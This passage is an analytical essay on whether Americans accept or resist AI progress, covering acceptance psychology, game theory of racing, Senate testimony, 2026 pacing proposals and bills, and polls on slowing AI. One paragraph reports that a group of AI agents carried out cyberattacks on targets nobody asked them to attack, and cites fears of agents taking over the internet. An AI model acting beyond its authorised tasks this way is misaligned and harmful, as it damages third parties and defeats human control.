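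If this applies to AI, it matters whether people merely expect advanced AI or believe it is inevitable. Those who think it will probably arrive but that Congress could still prevent it would become more opposed to it, and only those who think nothing can stop it would come to accept it. Bryson Gillette's 75% includes both groups, so people with opposite reactions could be counted together.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kay and colleagues, whose students viewed a large tuition increase more favorably as its chance rose from 20% to 80%. The later account predicts that students would resist an increase that still had a 20% chance of not happening. One possible explanation is that a tuition increase is a bad event that others decide on, whereas a ban on phone use stops people from doing something they do themselves. A company training a more powerful AI model is more like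 the tuition increase, and an employer ordering staff to use a chatbot is more like the ban. If so, people would gradually come to accept AI progress but react more angrily to being made to use AI.

The awkwardness could also be due to chance. The speed-limit experiment had about 25 people in each group and the phone experiment about 32, and some of the differences were only just statistically significant or fell short. Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The broad idea that certainty calms people and uncertainty provokes them deserves more trust than the claim that a tiny chance of escape is enough to provoke them.

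Laurin and colleagues add that people's sense that a restriction is certain may matter more than whether it is. They also note that some changes may be too abhorrent to rationalise even when they are certain, such as a government announcement that the state will arrange all marriages. And they suggest that citizens put up with a regime that seems permanent until they learn that a similar one has fallen. Harris's examples of treaties could have a similar effect by showing an audience that countries have stopped dangerous things before.

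### Does AI meet the conditions for acceptance?

A more recent paper on acceptance, *Bounded rationalization* (Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz, 2025), allows a fuller test. It reports seven experiments with 2,557 participants and concludes that people rationalise an outcome once they accept it, meaning that it feels "resolved and settled", even if they did not choose it. Andrea Costa describes one of the experiments for Bocconi University in *When Acceptance Kicks In, We Start Liking What We Get*. People rated features of hotels, learned two weeks later that their employer had booked one for them, and rated the hotels again. They came to prefer the hotel they had been given, mainly by deciding that its drawbacks mattered less. The same happened with dull transcription work and with charities that a computer or a coin flip had picked.

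According to Costa, people accept an outcome more readily when they believe they chose it, think it is final, or consent to the process that produced it, as voters do when they accept an election their side lost. They do not accept it when the process seems illegitimate. Participants who were told they could pick a free gift, and then were not allowed to, did not rationalise what they got.

Advanced AI does not seem final to the public. Most of Bryson Gillette's respondents wanted a pause, which makes sense only if the matter is still open. Ordinary chatbots, by contrast, are already in phones and offices, and hardly anyone expects them to disappear. People should therefore be much more accepting of the AI they use than of the superhuman AI that companies want to build. A poll that asks about "AI" in general could show opinion softening when people had become more accepting only of the AI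 they use.

Public consent to the process also looks weak. Devlin describes people as increasingly frustrated at having no say in how technology develops. Bryson Gillette's respondents tended to want scientists and regulators to make the decisions, and about half expected minimal safeguards. These people are more like the participants who lost their choice of gift than like voters who lost a fair election. The low scorers on the survey's quiz are an exception. They most often wanted the companies to decide, so they are probably the most likely to accept whatever the companies produce.

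Millions of people have chosen to use a chatbot, and that may make them view it more favorably. They have not chosen a race to build superhuman AI, although they may not distinguish between the two. Compulsion does not always provoke resistance, as the hotel experiment shows. Staff who think their employer is entitled to decide may come to accept a compulsory chatbot as readily as a hotel. Students who are required to use AI may not come to accept it if they never agreed that their university should decide such things.

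The experiments give little reason to expect that talk of inevitability has already reconciled many people to superhuman AI. Its future is too unsettled, and too few people have consented to how companies are building it. Many also see human extinction, the worst outcome, as a good reason not to develop it. More people will probably give in if advanced AI arrives without disaster and they start to feel that the question is settled.

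### How to tell giving up from giving in

Each response to the message that AI is inevitable should leave a different mark on surveys and on political behaviour:

| Response | How much people mind AI's pace | Support for slowing in polls | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | As much as before | Stays high | Falls |
| Giving in | Less | Falls | Falls |
| Reactance | More | Rises or becomes firmer | Rises, if action seems to have a chance |

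If people have given up, a campaign can cite a 73% majority and still get few people to its meetings. But low participation does not prove that they have given up, because most people never lobby a politician about anything, and many who want AI slowed may care more about prices or health care. A better test would compare people who are equally worried about AI, some of whom think governments could slow it and some of whom think nobody can, to see how many in each group have acted on that worry. If far fewer of those who think nobody can slow it have acted, some of them have probably given up.

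Pollsters can also mistake giving up for giving in. Someone who wants AI to slow down but thinks a pause is impossible may say she does not support one, because backing an unworkable policy seems silly to her. Her support for a pause has fallen, but she dislikes the pace of AI as much as ever. Pollsters could tell the difference by asking both whether people support a law to pause AI and whether they would be glad if development slowed.

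Showing people that a campaign has a real chance of success should bring back those who have given up, since only their estimate of its chances has changed. It should do little for people who have come to like the outcome they expect, because they would first need a reason to object to it. Researchers have looked more directly for the loss of will in studies of hopelessness about climate change and in an experiment that presented AI as replacing human labour.

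## The view that AI development cannot in practice be stopped

People who think AI is unstoppable may be right. If so, their belief is a sound judgement about companies and governments and needs no psychological explanation. People who argue this way want governments to steer AI rather than try to halt it, for instance by requiring safety tests or making developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

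### Why halting AI looks impossible

Developers have published many of the methods behind today's AI, and a country that banned research could not delete the copies people already have in other countries.

Competition also discourages any one company from stopping. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic expects a laboratory that pauses alone to fall behind without making AI much safer, so the company favours a joint pause by leading laboratories in several countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma,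 in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone slowed.

Governments face the same temptation. A US president who fears that China will build the most powerful AI first has a reason to refuse any limit that China does not accept, and China's leaders can reason the same way about the United States.

Even a signed agreement would need checking. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic cites treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and says companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same computer chips can serve customers one day and train a more powerful model the next, so inspectors would have to know what the chips are used for as well as where they are.

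Existing AI is nearly impossible to remove because its methods are published, but it does not follow that nobody can prevent a far more powerful system. Companies keep the weights of their best models (the numbers a model learns in training) secret, and they need a great deal of computing power to train a successor. Competition and the difficulty of inspection are reasons to expect that countries will fail to reach an agreement or will break one. But this is a forecast about what people will do, and similar forecasts would have been wrong about the treaties Harris cites.

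### What witnesses told the Senate

US senators heard these arguments early. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach recorded which interests each witness represented and sorted statements into recurring themes.

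Three ideas recurred in the testimony: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the country's values by building it. Industry witnesses often presented development as unavoidable and argued that laws to limit AI's spread were therefore neither possible nor desirable. The clearest example is William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, who told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", arguing that the algorithms are public and software can travel anywhere at the press of a button. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, never called AI inevitable. Leach infers that Altman assumed it because he described a choice between giving society time to adjust to AI and building a very powerful system in secret, without mentioning the option of not building it.

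Leach argues that belief in inevitability shaped how senators saw their role. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, noted that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI development to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

Blumenthal's words can also be read more narrowly, as a forecast that nobody would pause AI. His explanation was a lack of rules, which Congress could supply, so he may have thought a pause unlikely without thinking it impossible. As a senator, he also had a say in the outcome he was predicting.

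It is also unlikely that Dally gave senators the idea. He spoke at the third hearing, after Blumenthal had made his remark at the second and Senator Cory Booker had said at the first that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". The senators may have picked up the idea from the industry elsewhere or reached it on their own. Leach gives examples but no counts, so it is unclear how many witnesses thought AI inevitable. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study's list places only eight of the 21 in that industry alone. Five more combined industry ties with other work or had left the industry.

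Leach also points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves. They called AI inevitable but warned that strict rules would hold it back, which would mean its progress is not inevitable. IBM's Christina Montgomery, for example, urged Congress to reduce risks "without hindering innovation".

The two claims are compatible if American law can hold back American companies while others carry on. The argument then depends on the rivalry with China, which witnesses and senators also raised. Dally spoke of preserving the US lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried that China was insisting that its AI reinforce the values of the Communist Party. The rivalry is a reason for one country not to stop alone, but it does not show that the two countries could not stop together.

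### How a forecast can help to make itself true

Dotson feared that people who take technology's course as given stop trying to steer it. A simple example shows when that can happen.

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each values a joint slowdown at 3, a race at 1, and slowing while the other races at 0. If each values racing while the other slows at 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better for each company whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Its best choice therefore doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do.

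Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the company's leaders think the danger outweighs much of the profit. If *p* is the chance a company gives to the other slowing, then slowing is worth 3*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Two companies that each put the chance at 40% will race, and each will take the result as proof that a slowdown was unrealistic. With the same technology and preferences, both would have slowed if each had put the chance at 60%.

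Talk of inevitability can therefore prevent a slowdown among companies that would like one, but it matters much less among companies that want to race regardless. Those companies need a penalty to make them slow down. In the first version of the example, a fine of more than 1 for racing makes slowing the better choice whatever the other company does. The fine works only if someone can detect the racing, which is why so much of the debate is about inspection.

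### Why slowing is easier than stopping

AI development could be slowed even if it cannot be stopped. Stopping it for good would require every capable company and country to hold back indefinitely, whereas slowing it only requires the leading developers to take longer than they otherwise would. A weaker competitor that refused to slow down might shorten the delay but would not eliminate it.

Some of the people who most want a slowdown believe that AI cannot be stopped. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Amodei has also called stopping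 or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Steering AI often slows it, since safety tests and licences take time. A government that does not expect to prevent the technology can therefore still pursue the slow, heavily regulated development that most of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported. The belief that AI cannot be stopped is a serious problem only for the minorities who said nobody should ever build expert-level or superhuman AI.

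Supporters of pacing have not agreed on what it involves. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would be a blunder if developers later had to resume from a worse position, and prefers choosing how fast development goes. But he complains that nobody knows how to put pacing into effect, so opponents attack proposals its supporters never made.

### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

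On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole AI industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, which could let it advance faster than people could control it. A group of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

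He proposed that each company give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as banks sometimes do with regulators. Companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal.

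Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but feared the country would lose its edge. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considered significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

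Trump rejected a slowdown because he expected it to work, at least on American companies, and did not want the result. His objection therefore does not support the claim that nobody can slow AI. His refusal was a political decision, which he or a later president could reverse. The rivalry was still a real obstacle, since it was his reason for refusing.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the executives that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Amodei had already partly answered this by saying that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The executives' support for a slowdown suggests that they would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, as in the second version of the example, but this is weak evidence because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by persuading others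 to slow. When Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported in October that a draft law the company was circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than an existing bill.

China's position was unclear. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted China's cooperation but also wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded by condemning "fearmongering" and calling for all parties to work together on AI. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. These statements do not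 commit China to slowing down, but they do not fit the view that it will race whatever happens.

The American public seems to care less about the rivalry with China than the president does. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought it highly important to compete with China.

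### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym quotes him as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

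Anthropic held back one training run but did not stop its research, and the delay probably had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. On these figures, each two to three weeks of delay postponed those capabilities by about a day.

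Other measures might gain more. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, with auditors checking how they use it.

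| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 3.5 to 5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
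| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so their estimates do not independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland warns that the estimates are highly uncertain and that the 60- to 90-day figures generously assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

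Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can slow part of its work without waiting for its rivals. It also supports the view that one company can do little alone. After earlier temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing across the leading companies, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei hopes that pacing will provide an extra year or two, but of the measures in the table, only the cap on computing power is estimated to provide at least one.

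### How long the United States could slow alone

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the group's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 puts international coordination first. But the lead over China limits how much American companies can slow down without losing first place. If the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed while China keeps its pace, China closes half a month of the gap every month and catches up after 18 months. In that time, American companies make nine months' progress at their old speed, so the slowdown delays them by nine months, the length of their original lead.

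That assumes China's progress does not depend on America's. Chinese companies may build partly on American work, in which case slowing American companies would slow them too. If this reduced China to three-quarters of its normal speed, China would need 36 months to catch up, and the slowdown would gain 18 months.

Lifland thinks even this would be too short. In his view, reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. He wants it to resume only if negotiations fail, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China. People who are sure that China will never agree will see no point in trying this, so they won't find out whether China would have agreed.

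### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress had passed little AI legislation by the time of Amodei's call. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen but still sought rules. By then he was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

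*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that had appeared by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development, and the only one with a Republican backer.

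These bills are evidence that some legislators think the government can restrain the leading American companies. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown in September, but it has already begun to restrain them with measures that can delay a release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach to model releases into law, and a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

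The proposals are much weaker evidence that Congress will act, or act in time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the danger Amodei described in September could arrive within 6 to 12 months. The exception is a power for the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency orders halting a system, which would apply almost immediately.

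## How firm public support for slower development is

A legislator who votes for one of these bills needs voters to keep supporting it after opponents bring up lost growth and China. Bryson Gillette found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development, but it asked the question once, on behalf of a group that campaigns for such policies. If the 73% reflects a settled opinion, other pollsters should find similar majorities when they use different wording, ask in different months or mention the possible drawbacks of slowing.

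### Whether AI is moving too fast

Four pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI in 2026, and each found that a majority thought it was too fast. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

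In February, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that even younger adults took a mostly negative view of the pace. The highest figure, 71%, comes from an Economist/YouGov poll, which Tech Newsday reported in May in *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The lowest, 59%, comes from a January Fox News poll of voters, which Draeger (2026) describes in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

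| Pollster | Month in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | not reported |
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist and YouGov | May | 71% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

The 12-point gap between the highest and lowest figures is too wide to be due to chance alone. The pollsters questioned different groups (YouGov uses an opt-in panel, for example) and described AI as "developing", "advancing" or "moving". But in the three polls with full results, at least seven times as many people said AI was going too fast as said it was going too slow.

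People without an opinion probably do not account for the majority who said "too fast". Almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers, which add up to 99%, whereas 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Yet the share who said "too fast" was almost the same in both polls. The combined share for "about right" and "too slow" was 21% in Pew's poll and 35% in AP-NORC's. People who have no firm view but feel they should answer seem to choose "about right".

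Pew ran its survey seven months before Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected one, and AP-NORC ran its own about two weeks after. Neither statement seems to have changed the overall figure much. In the later poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans, even though Trump had defended the pace.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to act. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% not as fast. Some of those who were surprised may call AI too fast only to express that surprise. To find out what people want done, pollsters have to ask whether the government should regulate AI more, or whether companies should slow down or pause.

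### Regulating AI and slowing it

Large majorities want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults in which 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll of registered voters in which 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent.

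This support extends to people who are keen on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) breaks down an earlier round of the survey by the effect people expected AI to have on the country over ten years. Among those who expected a very positive effect, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 4% thought it had done too much. The group had 84 members, so the 43% could be off by more than ten points, but the gap is much too large to be chance. Among people who expected a very negative effect, 83% wanted more regulation.

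But people can want AI regulated without wanting it slowed, because many regulations would not delay anything. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults in which fewer than 6% opposed any of a set of requirements. One of these was that schools disclose when AI evaluates students, which would not force any company to postpone a model.

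Requiring companies to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, which could cause long delays, was also popular. In a poll of 2,000 adults commissioned by the campaign group Demand Progress, 76% supported such a requirement and 12% opposed it (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). The poll asked only whether companies should have to prove their systems safe, so some supporters may not have considered how long that would take or whether anyone knows how to do it.

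Results vary more when polls ask about slowing AI itself. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, collects American polls from that year. When Public First offered three options, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, offered only two options, and 72% chose slowing down while 12% chose moving more quickly.

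The two results fit together if nearly everyone who was content with the current pace chose to slow down when a pollster didn't offer their preferred answer, since 33% and 39% add up to 72%. If so, many people in 2023 would have accepted a slowdown without wanting one much. By 2026 fewer people chose the middle option, which drew between 19% and 33% in the polls on pace, all of which offered it. This is probably partly because opinion has moved since 2023 and partly because people find it easier to say that AI is moving too fast than to say that someone should slow it down.

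Given the choice in the Quinnipiac poll described earlier, more people wanted companies to slow AI development than to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days after Amodei's call, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The majority can disappear when a question is about the government promoting AI. In December 2025, CBS News (2025) asked adults whether the Trump administration was focusing too much, too little or about the right amount on "promoting AI development". Forty-five percent said too much, 43% about right and 12% not enough. Trump's name invites people to answer by party, and some may have been thinking about how the president spends his time. Still, almost four times as many people said too much as said not enough. When YouGov (2026) asked in February about companies, without mentioning the president, 54% said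 they were investing too much in AI, 22% the right amount and 4% too little.

### Pausing some kinds of development

The polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 about a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations are in place. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% favoured it, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. That is close to the 64% support Bryson Gillette found two months later for a pause lasting until the technology is proven safe.

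In Verasight's poll, 36% strongly favoured the pause and 31% somewhat favoured it, while 5% strongly opposed it and 11% somewhat opposed it. A good argument against pausing might win over many of those who somewhat favoured it, so support could fall well below half. But among people with strong views, supporters outnumbered opponents by about seven to one.

The question might have encouraged support, since it told respondents that some experts had proposed a pause and mentioned nobody who disagreed. YouGov tested for this kind of bias in 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. It used three versions of its question. One mentioned the letter's more than 1,000 signatories, and another briefly gave the case against a pause. Rethink Priorities reports that support ranged from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23% across the three versions. Including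 the case against made almost no difference, with 60% in support and 21% opposed.

Rethink Priorities got only 51% support, with 25% opposed, when it ran its own two-sided version. It attributes the lower support to its more neutral wording, but that can explain only part of the gap, because YouGov's two-sided question got as much support as the others. Rethink Priorities also toned down its question by writing that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter. But its 2,444 respondents came from Prolific, whose users were nine points less supportive of a ban on sentient AI in the comparison by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis. The gap between the two pause results is also nine points. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to match the population, but such adjustments may not remove a bias that age, income and politics do not explain.

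The polls AI Impacts collected suggest that changes in wording move people between supporting a pause and having no opinion, but turn few into opponents. Across five questions about a pause in 2023, support ranged from 49% to 80%, while opposition stayed between 19% and 25%. Support was lowest when the AI Policy Institute described the pause as "legally enforced" and highest on a YouGov question that left almost nobody undecided.

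Rethink Priorities warned that some respondents might be giving "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot about a subject new to them. But respondents' answers were consistent with one another. Support for a pause was higher among people who expected more harm from AI, worried more about it or thought extinction more likely, and those who expected clearly more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

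Expecting very capable AI did not have the same link with support for a pause. Women were less likely than men to think that AI would become more intelligent than people, and more likely to support pausing it. The oldest respondents were also more sceptical about AI's future than younger ones, and the most supportive of a pause. But in Bryson Gillette's survey two years later, people aged 55 and over were more likely than younger people to expect expert-level AI, and still tended to want caution. Older people favoured caution in both surveys, but their expectations of AI appear to have changed a great deal, though the questions differed.

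### Support when slowing has a cost

Most of these questions let people support a slowdown without giving anything up, but a few pollsters in 2025 and 2026 asked people to choose between caution and speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that the annual Axios Harris Poll 100 asked whether companies should take their time to get AI right or advance rapidly. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries such as China. Demand Progress offered a choice between government oversight and faster progress, and Rutgers offered one between strict and minimal regulation.

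| Poll | Cautious answer | Share | Other answer | Share | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | 77% | Advance rapidly | 23% | 0% |
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | More oversight, even if progress is slower | 54% | Faster progress, even with less oversight | 23% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead | about 20% | not reported |
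| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of risks | 59% | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 25% | 16% |

Support for caution varies by 26 points across the four polls, and support for speed by only five. Much of the variation comes from whether people could decline to choose. Among people who picked a side, 70% chose caution in both the Demand Progress and the Rutgers polls, which is much closer to the other two. Between a fifth and a quarter of Americans seem to want fast development whatever alternative they are offered. This is similar to the share who opposed a pause in 2023, and somewhat larger than the 16% who opposed the pause in Verasight's poll.

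Several of these questions made caution sound better than it might in a real debate, since hardly anyone is against getting things right. Slower progress is no sacrifice for the majority who already think AI is moving too fast, so the words "even if progress is slower" do little to test their support.

A Fox News poll mentioned a more serious risk, that countries such as China might get ahead, and about four in five voters still favored careful development. If most voters were as worried about the rivalry with China as the president is, fewer should have chosen that answer. But respondents may have assumed that American companies could be careful and still stay ahead. A stricter test would ask whether they would want American companies to slow down even if that meant China would take the lead.

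A Politico poll on data centres, reported by Draeger, suggests that a personal sacrifice could matter far more. In that poll, 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% when the pollster said it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% when the increase was $50. None of the questions in the table mentioned a sacrifice of that kind. A pollster could ask people whether they would accept a two-year wait for a new cancer drug, or a smaller pension because technology shares had fallen. Mentioning the drug delay would probably reduce support for slowing more than mentioning China did, since 83% of Bryson Gillette's respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

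People may also be more open to arguments against slowing AI when they hear them in full. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the polling group Data for Progress had respondents read one message for slowing AI and one against it. Fifty-six percent agreed with the first and 35% with the second, the largest share against slowing in any of the American polls described here.

### Whether opinions last

A pollster can find the same majority every month even if the people in it keep changing. To find out whether individuals keep their opinions, researchers have to question the same people again. Annenberg did this in 2026 with 1,241 adults, first in February or March and then in June or July.

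The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%. Among people who took part both times, the average increase was 3.4 points, but the true change could be anywhere from a 0.3-point fall to a 7.1-point rise, so opinion may not have moved. The share rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats.

Annenberg also calculated how closely each person's answers in the two rounds matched for some of its other questions. A correlation of 1 means that people's first-round answers perfectly predict their second-round answers, and 0 means that they predict nothing. The correlation was 0.64 for the effect people expected AI to have on the country and 0.66 for how often they used AI. People were therefore about as consistent in judging AI's future as in reporting their own recent behaviour, which would be unlikely if they made up their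 answers on the spot. But a correlation of 0.64 also means that many people changed their answers within a few months. Annenberg did not publish a correlation for the question about regulation.

Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months. Data centres had become a local political issue, with visible effects and campaigns against them. Views on slowing AI could also shift quickly if politicians started arguing about it at elections, though nobody knows which side would gain.

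Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* puts the share who thought AI did more harm than good at nearly 40%, up from 31% a year earlier. Support for regulation has been steadier. Quinnipiac University found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose modestly, from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

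Americans may also care more about AI than they used to. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years before. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, but this can't be compared with the Fox News figures, because someone can call AI very worrying without thinking about it from week to week.

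### Economic fears and party loyalty

People's views on slowing AI depend partly on whom they expect AI to hurt. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, studied these expectations among 6,056 Americans and Canadians recruited from YouGov's opt-in panel in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company adopting generative AI. They then predicted what would happen to the company's profits, the quality and price of its products and the demand for them, and its workers' skills, pay, jobs and inequality.

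The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four groups. The largest, with 37.5% of respondents, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages, reduce hiring and make products worse and more expensive, so that only companies would gain. Another 33.5% expected AI to make workers better at their jobs and improve products. A further 17% mostly answered that they did not know, and 12% thought AI would make little difference.

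Respondents then chose up to three policies from a list of ten. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular overall. Those who expected AI to replace workers were more likely than the optimists to choose taxing AI, regulating it or reducing immigration, while the optimists were more likely to choose education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues interpret the first group's choices as a wish to preserve existing jobs and slow AI adoption. The limit of three makes this a better test than asking about each policy separately, because people who chose regulation had fewer choices left for other policies.

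But adopting AI is different from developing more powerful AI, and the study did not cover development. A worker could want to keep chatbots out of call centres and have no view on superhuman AI. The 37.5% is also too small to explain the 2026 majorities alone. Either many people have become more pessimistic since the study, or many of the undecided and the optimists also think AI is moving too fast. Even the optimists in 2023 tended to expect prices to rise and hiring to fall.

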